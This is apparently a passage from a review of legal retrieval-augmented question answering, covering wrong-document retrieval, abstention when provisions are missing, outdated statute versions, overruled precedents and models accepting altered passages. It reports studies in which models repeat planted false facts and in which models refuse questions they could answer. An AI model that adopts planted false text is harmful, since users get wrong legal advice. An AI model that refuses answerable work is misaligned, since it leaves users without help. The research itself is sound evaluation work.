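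Reuter and colleagues expected summaries designed with legal experts to work even better than the plain summaries. The expert-designed summaries listed details that distinguish one agreement from another, such as its duration and governing law, but overall they did no better. For the Evelozcity question, they led the system to the opening boilerplate of the right agreement, perhaps because so much detail about the document obscured the content of the individual passage.

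Even with the plain summaries, about 19% of retrieved passages came from the wrong document, averaged over the four collections and several result lengths, and the results contained only 42% of the needed text. The test did not cover statutes or finished answers. But standard clauses rarely show whose contract they come from, so a model could accurately report a clause from the wrong contract and give an answer that is grounded in the retrieved text but wrong.

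### One provision withheld

A second part of SearchFireSafety tests what models do when a needed provision is missing. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about pairs of linked provisions, each meant to be answerable only with both texts. They kept 3,395 of the 5,091 questions. The questions they removed included 1,076 that a reader could answer from the first provision alone.

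The "floor area" problem, which appears here too, asks which definition to use for the one-thirtieth test. It offers four definitions and a fifth option, "Cannot be answered with the given information". A model given both Article 2 and Article 119 should choose the centreline definition. A model given only Article 2 should choose the fifth option, since the prompt included an instruction to do so if the context lacked the answer.

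| Model | Correct with both texts | Declined with both texts | Correctly declined with one withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 13% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 4% | 54% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 82% | 8% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 6% | 51% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 84% | 5% | 43% |

The five models performed similarly when they had both texts. When one text was withheld, HyperClovaX gave an unsupported answer to more than half of the questions and GPT-4o to just over a quarter. GPT-4o had also written the questions, which may have helped it. With both texts, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer only 1.3% of the time, but its caution also led it to decline 13.4% of questions that it had the means to answer.

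Some of the unsupported answers may have been legally correct. When a provision was missing, the scoring counted every choice except "cannot be answered" as wrong, including the true definition of floor area. The models answered 56 to 67% of the questions correctly with no text at all, so they could often remember or guess the missing rule. Even when such an answer is correct, it is ungrounded, and a user cannot check it against the passages. Relying on memory is also risky in this field because South Korea reorganised its fire-safety code in 2022, and Chae and colleagues found that models trained on earlier text often gave obsolete standards.

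The team also trained the two Qwen3 models further on legal text. Their scores improved when they were given no text and when they were given both texts, but they declined to answer less often when a text was missing. Chae and colleagues think the training made the models more fluent in the subject and more likely to commit to an answer. A vendor that trains its model on law may therefore make it more accurate on ordinary questions but worse at noticing when a text is missing.

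These models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from 2025, so the percentages do not describe the best current systems.

### How much depends on the retriever

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested newer models and tried to separate the retriever's errors from the model's. Their knowledge base has 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a manual for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. They wrote 100 questions that require expert knowledge of criminal law, each with a reference answer and one labelled passage that supports it. They deliberately worded the questions differently from the passages. Every answer is in the knowledge base, so the benchmark tests retrieval and reading but not what happens when the governing text is missing.

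Butler and Butler combined three embedding models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and ran all six pairs. GPT-5.2 also served as judge. For each answer they recorded three values:

- *c* = 1 if the answer is correct, meaning that it entails the model answer, and 0 otherwise.
- *g* = 1 if the answer is grounded in the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise.
- *r* = 1 if the retriever found the labelled passage, and 0 otherwise.

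A rule then assigns each error to one of three types:

| Type of error | Condition |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | *g* = 0 |
| Retrieval error | *g* = 1 ∧ *c* = 0 ∧ *r* = 0 |
| Reasoning error | *g* = 1 ∧ *c* = 0 ∧ *r* = 1 |

The symbol ∧ means "and". Groundedness comes first under this rule, so an ungrounded answer is a hallucination even if it is correct. Butler and Butler defend this choice by arguing that a lawyer has to be able to verify an answer. But it hides some of the retriever's failures. If the retriever misses the passage and the model then invents a legal rule, the answer counts as a hallucination, although the error began with the search. The scoring rule also has no category for abstention. A refusal cannot entail the reference answer, so a sensible "the passages do not cover this" counts as an error, just as a misleading answer does.

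| Embedding model | Language model | Correct | Grounded | Labelled passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 76% | 87% | 52% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

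Changing the embedding model raised average correctness from 74% to 94%, while changing the language model moved it by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. The language model did affect groundedness when retrieval was poor. With either of the two weaker embedding models, GPT-5.2's answers were grounded 9 or 10 points less often than Gemini's, but with Kanon there was no detectable difference. GPT-5.2 may be more likely to invent facts when the retrieved passages do not help.

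Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that sells Kanon 2 Embedder and paid for the benchmark. They disclose this, and they published their data and code so that others can repeat the test. Their interest still matters because the large effect behind their main conclusion, that the retriever has more influence than the language model, comes entirely from their own product. Without Kanon, the other two embedding models differ by only 2.5 points in average correctness, about as little as the two language models do. The effect could well be real, and SearchFireSafety also shows answers improving when the model receives the right provisions, but an independent test with more retrievers would make the case stronger.

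With Text Embedding 3 Large, the retriever found the labelled passage for only 52% of questions, yet about 76% of the answers were correct. Memory explains some of the difference, but the table shows that it cannot explain most of it for Gemini. Gemini answered 77 questions correctly, and at most 52 of those had the labelled passage, so at least 25 correct answers came without it. Only four of Gemini's answers were ungrounded, so at least 21 of the 25 had support in some other passage. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation shows that at least 11 of the 24 correct answers without the labelled passage had such support.

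The manual evidently covers many points in more than one place, and Butler and Butler acknowledge that passages other than the labelled one can be relevant. Scoring a retriever against a single labelled passage can therefore make it look worse than it is. Butler and Butler's rule for assigning blame also records a retrieval error when the retriever returns a different but adequate passage and the model misreads it.

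### When is the evidence sufficient?

To abstain at the right times, a system has to judge whether its passages contain enough for an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context for a question as sufficient if there is a plausible answer given the information in it. Article 2 alone is not sufficient context for the corridor question, but adding Article 119 makes it sufficient.

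A system can apply this test while answering because the test doesn't require knowing the true answer. But false or outdated passages can also be sufficient, so a repealed article that plainly answers the question passes.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether a context was sufficient to answer a question, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. They then tested several models on general-knowledge questions and found that the models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Much of that drop was useful, because the passages answered many of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

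More recent results are better for models that search once. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how often models declined questions they could not answer from their sources. Gemini 3 Flash declined 4% of these questions without retrieval and 71% after one search. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 43% and 70%. When the models could search repeatedly, as many newer assistants do, the rates fell to 67% for Gemini 3 Flash and 53% for GPT-5 mini. Repeated searching raised GPT-5 mini's answer accuracy only from 74% to 77%. Each search adds more related material, which may make it harder to notice that the answer is still missing.

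### Near misses are the hard cases

Models easily detect that the text they need is missing when the retrieved passages are clearly irrelevant. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five irrelevant documents with every question. Two of them detected the problem more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5-nano did so 94% of the time. But this test is too easy, because real retrievers choose the passages that look most relevant.

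Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested four open-weight models on questions from Legal RAG Bench. For each question, they removed the labelled passage and everything else in its part of the manual, then gave the models ten other passages. The models correctly refused to answer 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74 to 77% of the time when BM25 or a good embedding model had picked them. A few of the answers they did give may have had support elsewhere in the manual, but most of the drop probably comes from passages that discuss the right subject without including the needed rule.

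The same models also refused questions they could have answered. Given only the right passage, they attempted an answer 81% of the time, and this fell to 70–75% when nine similar passages were added. When the passages don't contain the answer, such a system would still give an unsupported one about a quarter of the time, and it would refuse about a quarter of the questions it could answer.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) ran a harder test with current but mostly inexpensive models. American judges often cite a case and state its holding, the point it decided, in brackets. The models saw a passage with the holding removed and had to pick it from five candidates or answer "none". In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding in 38% of these items, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude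 Haiku 5.5 in 81%. When the true holding was present, each model wrongly answered "none" less than 5% of the time.

All the models that can reason step by step ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the leading models may do much better at full effort. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which training models to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average. The paper also points out that people without lawyers may leave out a fact because they do not know it matters, a problem no database can fix. It cites an earlier study in which models given incomplete requests silently assumed the missing details 41% of the time.

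### Telling the model to stay within its sources

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested one on three-part questions, some about UK immigration rules. The reference notes often covered only one or two of the parts. One set of notes stated that a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare as the applicant. It did not specify the entitlement, but a reader might easily conclude that care is free for the whole family.

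Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the question parts that the material did not cover. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say if the material did not cover part of the question, the rate fell to zero. With the same instruction, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 90% to 6%, but the model also began to withhold 7% of the answers that the material supported.

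The instruction did not stop the models from overstating the text they had. "Most programmes require 6.5", referring to an English test score, became "the score needed is 6.5", and "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became "you need explicit consent". Dropping "most" or "such as" can change a legal rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such added claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17%. The study is a pilot with 30 cases by one author, so the examples may be more useful than the exact rates.

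Similar instructions worked much less well in other tests. Chen and colleagues told twelve small open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of those that had it. The models in SearchFireSafety also had clear instructions. The type of gap may explain much of the difference. Mohammadi's questions had separate parts, and a missing part is fairly easy to notice. It is harder to notice that a definition is missing or that a passage only comes close to answering the question. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models with an instruction to abstain answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but between 14% and 74% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer.

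A separate program can check the evidence before the model writes an answer. Chen and colleagues built one that checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether they are sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient set higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading model on the same task and 50% for guessing. The check takes a few hundredths of a second, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on legal questions.

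### What a refusal costs

A system that declines every doubtful question will make few mistakes, but it will also withhold many correct answers. In the study by Joren and colleagues, leading models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the question was yes-or-no and easy to guess, and sometimes the passages supplied one step of the answer and the model's training supplied the other.

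Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and let the operator choose how cautious the system should be. This raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% among the questions the system still answered. The method suits general knowledge better than law, because an answer the model partly remembers may be correct but give a lawyer no source to cite.

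How cautious a system should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that a refusal costs the user one unit of trouble and a wrong answer costs *k* units. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*), so answering is better than refusing when

*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

If a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Demir, who also weights wrong answers against refusals, knows of no study that has measured how much worse a wrong answer is in legal research.

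In Demir's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all items and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, wrong holdings fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. The second model prevented 9.0 wrong holdings per hundred items but added 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it was worth using if a wrong holding is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review.

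A lawyer who gets an unnecessary refusal can usually search elsewhere, but someone facing eviction without a lawyer may have nowhere else to look, or may turn to a general chatbot with no legal database. Unnecessary refusals are also common. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that even a large open model, Qwen3-235B, declined to answer about 12% of the questions for which it had enough information, and some defences against poisoned documents add further refusals.

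An assistant can give a partial answer and name the text it is missing. For the corridor question, an assistant that found only Article 2 could explain the one-thirtieth rule and add that it did not retrieve Article 119 of the Building Act's decree, which defines floor area. The petitioner would then know which text to look up, and the operator could search the database for that article to find out whether it was absent or the retriever had missed it.

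## What happens when the retrieved law is not the version that applies?

A retriever can return the wrong version of the right article, and a check for missing evidence will not catch that error. The assistant may then apply a superseded rule to new facts, or today's rule to facts that an older one governs.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give examples of both from German law. Until the end of 2024, a tenant claiming hardship had to object to the termination of a lease in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. An assistant that retrieved the old text would wrongly tell a tenant in February 2025 that an emailed objection was invalid.

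The opposite mistake could occur if someone asked about a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017. The officer then needed a judge's order unless waiting for one would endanger the investigation. An amendment dropped this requirement for certain traffic offences in August 2017, so an assistant with only the current text could wrongly call the officer's order lawful.

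### Which date decides

The as-of date is usually the date of the events in question, because most legal systems avoid applying new rules retroactively. A database can use this date only if it records when each version of a law applied. A statute may enter into force months after publication and start to apply later still. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) notes that a European standard for labelling legislation records entry into force and applicability separately. If a database stores only the publication date, an assistant may present a rule as current law before anyone has to follow it.

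Recording when the database changed also helps. Suppose a rule changes on 1 January and the publisher updates the text on 15 January. An assistant that gave the old rule on 5 January may have read its database correctly, but only the update date can show this afterwards.

Old versions of a law can be hard to obtain. De Martim explains that recovering the text for a past date means applying the amendments in the right order.

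When a law is replaced, transitional rules determine which law applies to matters that began under the old one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules for the Chinese Civil Code, which took effect in 2021. The older statutes generally still govern earlier events, so a court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply a repealed law. But the Code can apply retroactively to fill a gap in the old law or to better protect the parties' rights. For contracts that span the change, the date of signing and the date of performance can point to different laws.

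### Why a search cannot tell two versions apart

As in the ChatLaw search that returned a repealed tort statute, near-identical texts get nearly the same score, and successive versions of an article may differ by a single word. Suppose that two versions of the tenant rule each contain 40 different words and differ in only one, "written" in the old version and "text" in the new. If a vector simply records which words occur, the cosine similarity between the versions is 39/40, or 0.975. A nine-word question that shares four words with both versions then gets the same score for each:

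4 / √(9 × 40) ≈ 0.21

The two versions get the same score unless the question includes one of the two words that differ, and that word can favour the wrong version. For example, a tenant who asks whether an objection has to be "written" raises the score of the old rule. Embedding models capture more than shared words, but they still represent the two versions as similar. A date in the question doesn't help much either, because an article seldom states when it was in force.

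*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) shows how common this is in French tax law. Article 219 of the tax code sets the standard rate of corporate tax, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and has been 25% since 2022. The article number stayed the same throughout. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions. If a database held all of them and could not filter them by date, a search could return only versions of that one article.

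### The Munich test

Prior and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich wanted to measure both kinds of error. They took successive versions of provisions from six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions with answers, and two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them. The rejected questions included those for which both versions of a provision led to the same result.

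| Question type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The law changed after the model's training | 115 | A tenant objects by email in February 2025. |
| An older version applies | 113 | A police officer orders a blood sample in March 2017. |
| Several provisions apply, at least one in an older version | 84 | An auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped liability at €1 million, and the cap is now €1.5 million. |

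The models answered in four settings. In one they relied on memory, and in another they could search the web. In the other two, they received statutes from a database limited to versions in force on the as-of date. Vector search selected the provisions in one of these settings, and the model chose them from the statute's table of contents in the other.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version of the law applied. A legal expert independently scored 192 answers and mostly agreed with Gemini, though less often about the provisions cited. The table shows the share of answers with a perfect score on three of the criteria, for questions about law that changed after training.

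| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, memory | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, filtered, table of contents | 83% | 46% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, filtered, vector search | 83% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory | 24% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, filtered, table of contents | 83% | 50% | 71% |
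| Claude Sonnet 3.7, filtered, vector search | 87% | 51% | 70% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those outcomes right. ChatGPT-5.1 probably did worse than that from memory because it was applying the old rule. The reviewers had removed questions on which the version of the law made no difference, so correctly applying the old rule would give the wrong outcome. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer from memory. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions, which partly explains its lower score.

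Even with the right law available, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. But the table counts only perfect scores, and the average score in the filtered settings was between 0.78 and 0.88 on every criterion, so many of the other answers were mostly right. Still, a lawyer who relied on the 83% figure would often get a correct conclusion with a flaw in the argument.

Prior and colleagues used newer models for the questions that needed one older provision. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with filtered retrieval. ChatGPT-5.2 did so 50% of the time from memory, 47% with web search and 73% with filtered retrieval. DeepSeek v3.2 reached only 44 to 50% with filtered retrieval, so supplying the right version did not help every model equally. Questions that combined several provisions were harder to reason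 through. With filtered retrieval, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning was fully correct on 29 to 37% of them, compared with 49 to 53% of questions that needed a single provision.

Web search was also less reliable for older facts. On questions that needed an older version of the law, average outcome scores with web search were 0.20 to 0.24 higher for facts from after October 2014 than for earlier facts. The other settings showed no significant difference, which suggests that the search engines favoured recent texts. The models may also write poor queries. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* that legal search agents rarely put a date in their queries, even though the same facts can lead to opposite conclusions about probation under the 2009 and 2023 versions of China's Criminal Law.

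### How the date filter works

The tenant's email shows what the filter does. The landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objects by email on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it did not arrive as a letter signed by hand. Section 574b of the Civil Code governs the form of the objection, and the system with vector search proceeds as follows:

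1. A pattern-matching rule extracts the as-of date, *t*, from the question. Here it should be 20 February 2025, the date of the objection.
2. Software keeps a stored version only if *t* falls between the version's start date and its end date. The old section 574b ended on 31 December 2024, so it drops out. The version that began on 1 January 2025 stays.
3. The language model identifies the statute that applies, in this case the Civil Code.
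4. The retriever compares the question with the remaining passages and picks the six most similar.
5. The system gives the model the full provisions that contain these passages, and the model writes the answer.

Only one version of section 574b is left when the vector search begins. That version requires "text form", meaning a readable statement that names the sender and is on a durable medium. An email meets that requirement, so the tenant's objection is valid.

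When Prior and colleagues removed the filter in a test on some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, but they give no figure. The table doesn't show how much the filter itself contributed, because the models in the filtered settings also had a collection of statutes that they lacked when they answered from memory, and the statutes alone would have helped.

The filter works only if it uses the right date. Suppose the landlord had given notice on 20 December 2024 and the tenant had emailed on 3 January 2025. The reference answer uses the law in force when the tenant objected, so the email would still be valid unless a transitional rule said otherwise. A filter that used the earlier date would retrieve the old rule and lead to the opposite answer. A simple date-matching pattern would also be unreliable for a question that says "last winter". Fan and colleagues instead had a language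 model convert the time references in a question into standard dates, but that model can also make mistakes.

The stored dates also have to be right. Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of past statutes that software can easily read, so Prior and colleagues took the texts and dates from buzer.de, a private site with unofficial versions. The questions and reference answers came from the same source. If buzer.de had a wrong start date and the reviewers overlooked it, an assistant that repeated the mistake would be marked correct. A date filter also can't protect against a false text with plausible dates, such as an invented amendment notice.

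### When current law is enough

A database of current law can greatly help the many users who ask only about current law. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese assistant built with 296 laws from the national legal database, all in force. On 500 questions that asked for the text of a provision, 364 of the assistant's answers scored higher with retrieval than without it.

When asked for Article 14 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law, the assistant with retrieval gave the current text, which protects consumers' personal information. Without retrieval, the same trained model gave an older text that lacked this protection. The legislature added it in 2013, so the model's version was more than a decade out of date. When asked for Article 36 of the law on sole proprietorships, the model without retrieval gave Article 32 instead.

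These examples are strong evidence that retrieval can correct a model's outdated memory. However, the task was to reproduce a text, which is easier than applying it to a client's facts. The count of 364 also includes answers that improved but were still not fully correct. In a separate test of 769 questions about specific provisions, the retriever found the right provision about 81% of the time.

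A collection that has only current laws cannot answer a question about a repealed one. Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about French tax figures that applied on a stated date. The models gave the right article and figure 3.0% of the time from memory, 2.7% when given the current version of the right article, and 98.3% with a database of 32,436 versions.

The two low scores mostly reflect how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They excluded any that a model could answer from memory, and for all but one of the rest, the current text no longer contained the required figure. The 98.3% score is more informative because it shows that models can use the right version once they have it. The French system searches for five articles, then uses the date to pick a version of each, so near-identical versions of one article don't fill several of the five places. But 84%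 of the questions named the article and all of them stated a date, which a client describing a problem often would not do.

### Models prefer the newer law

When nobody states which date matters, the model has to infer it from the facts. Huang and colleagues tested this on a sample from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Half of the judgments applied the Civil Code and half applied the statutes it replaced. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but no retrieved text, and had to name the provisions that applied.

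The score compares the model's list with the court's:

score = provisions named by both in the same version / provisions named by either

A model would score zero if it named two articles of the Civil Code when the court had cited the corresponding two articles of the old Contract Law. All nine models in the main test averaged above 70% when the Code applied and below 25% when an older statute did. Newer models did better, but the gap between the two kinds of case was still large. On the old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 41% at its best setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 32%.

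The models knew much of the relevant law. When shown a provision that the Code had changed, they could tell whether it came from the Code or the older statute at least 88% of the time, and they answered more than 80% of questions about the transitional rules correctly. But they often failed to use this knowledge in a real case. A short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law was retroactive raised GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases from 8% to 44% at a low reasoning setting. Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases, so their results don't show whether it would also make models choose the old law when the Code applies.

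A model's memory is also a poor substitute for stored dates. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chinese test in which Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct effective date of a statute's version up to 88% of the time, but identified the version in force on a given day only about 61% of the time. No other model did better on the second task. A database can look up the version in force, provided that someone has worked out which day matters.

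### Overruled precedents

A collection of statutes that records when each version applied still misses changes made by courts. De Martim points out that binding decisions can change what a constitutional clause means while its words stay the same. Courts also overrule earlier decisions.

Early tests of whether models could recognise an overruling were easy. *LegalBench* (2023) showed a model a short excerpt and asked whether the excerpt overruled an earlier decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) used full opinions, typically about 17,600 words long, from 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one.

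Each model received the text of the later decision and had to name every case that the decision overruled, confirm that the decision overruled a particular earlier case, and reject the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one.

| Model | Named all overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
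| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

The two best models made different mistakes when asked to confirm an overruling. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. The denials are more dangerous because a lawyer might take them to mean that the precedent still stands. GPT-5 also named the overruled cases less accurately for older decisions. It was correct 82% of the time for decisions since 1954 but only 35% of the time for those before 1882, a sample of just 17.

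The test could not measure false alarms, because the correct answer to its confirmation question was always "true". A program that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The scores near zero are surprisingly low for questions about a fact stated in the text, so the prompt or the answer format may have contributed. All five models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. The later test by Demir and Canbaz used models from the same generation, so neither test shows how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

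A legal question-answering system may face a harder task than the models in these tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the overruling decision, but a retriever may return only the overruled case. The system then depends on a citator to show that the case was overruled, and the citator may be wrong.

### Overruled on one point

Even an accurate "overruled" label can mislead, because a decision may settle several legal questions and a later court may reject its answer to only one of them. One pair that Zhang and colleagues used is *House v. Mayo* (1945) and *Hohn v. United States* (1998). In *Hohn*, the Supreme Court overruled the part of *House* that limited the Court's power to review certain refusals to let prisoners appeal. *House* also dealt with a defendant's right to consult his own lawyer before pleading guilty, and *Hohn* did not overrule that part.

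An assistant that excluded every overruled case would lose *House* as an authority on the right to a lawyer, while one that ignored the overruling might cite *House* for a limit on the Court's power that no longer exists. The assistant needs a warning that identifies the point the later court rejected, and that warning has to stay attached to the passage about that point when software splits the judgment. Later courts can also weaken a case without overruling it, by criticising its reasoning or by "distinguishing" it, which means finding that its rule does not fit different facts.

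The date filter used for statutes is unsuitable for precedents. In the United States, a new Supreme Court interpretation generally applies to cases that are still pending, even if the facts predate it. A filter that kept only the decisions that were valid on the date of the facts could therefore retrieve a precedent that the court hearing the case is no longer allowed to follow.

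## Does the model notice when the retrieved text is false?

A passage from the right statute, with the right dates, can still misstate the rule because of a scanning error, a faulty consolidation or deliberate tampering. If the model learned the correct rule in training, it may notice the error. A disagreement between a retrieved passage and what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge) is called a knowledge conflict.

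A correct passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Suppose a model's training ended in 2024, before German tenants could object by email, and the retriever returns the 2025 rule that allows it. In the same database, a scanning error has changed a ten-day deadline to sixteen days. A model that always follows its sources will get the email rule right and the deadline wrong, while one that always trusts its memory will do the reverse.

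### Why a fixed rule fails

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show mathematically that neither habit can suit every database. They give a system one point for a correct answer, subtract one for a wrong answer and give nothing for an abstention. Let π be the share of retrieved passages that give the right answer, and *m* the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory. In the simplest case, a system that always follows the passage has an expected score of

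π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1

and a system that always answers from memory has an expected score of 2*m* − 1. Following the passage is better whenever π is greater than *m*. If 95% of the passages are right and the model's memory is right 70% of the time, the scores are 0.90 and 0.40. For last month's amendment, *m* is close to zero, so the passage is nearly always the better guide. For a famous old rule in a badly scanned collection, memory might do better.

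Even with a score of 0.90, the system that follows its passages repeats every error in them. It needs evidence about which source is right on each question to catch those errors without rejecting new law. The size of the disagreement between the model and the passage doesn't provide it. Pham and Tran measured how much a passage changed the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the start of its answer. With false passages, the average change was 0.375 when the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 when it could not. The system also needs an estimate of π, which an operator cannot give without knowing how accurate the database is.

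A model may answer a question correctly by itself but get it wrong when the retrieved text is false. Pham and Tran asked general-knowledge questions and supplied facts from Wikidata, a public database, after changing the fact that gave the answer. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B could answer by itself, it was right only 8% of the time when given the false fact. Its instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge. When the model first wrote notes about the supplied facts from its own knowledge, it was right 67% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, this step raised the same figure from 12% to 32%.

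### Experiments with altered passages

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early large test, used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, but not law. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document whose answer the researchers had changed by a small or large amount. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time.

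Wu and colleagues found that the models were better at rejecting absurd changes than plausible ones. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, it kept its own answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong. Errors in legal databases are often plausible, so a model that mainly rejects absurd changes would miss many of them. The models were also more likely to accept a document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

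The models in ClashEval are now old, but later models also accept many false passages. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one with no answer. About half of the events happened before the models' training ended, and the rest happened afterwards. The baseline prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. A second prompt told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. The table shows how often each model gave the planted false answer.

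| Model | Earlier events, baseline | Earlier events, checking | Later events, baseline | Later events, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 75% | 92% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 87% | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 87% | 89% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 72% | 61% |

Instructing the models to check that a passage was relevant, complete and consistent made every model worse on earlier events. A fluent false passage can pass all three checks, and the prompt then requires the model to answer from it. The instruction also made GPT-5.1 refuse true passages, and its accuracy with them fell from 92% to 63%. Instructing a legal assistant to verify its sources and answer only from them could therefore increase errors when a source is false.

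Another prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On earlier events, it restored between 83% and 99% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. But when Lai and Huang tried it with o4-mini on later events, the model still gave the false answer 75% of the time, compared with 82% under the baseline. The model had never learned the facts it needed to correct the passage, and the same problem arises with recent amendments.

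In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered documents. It answered 63% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 74% when told to override claims that contradicted established facts. It answered 78% correctly when told to state the document's answer, state its own answer, identify the claim on which they differed and then decide.

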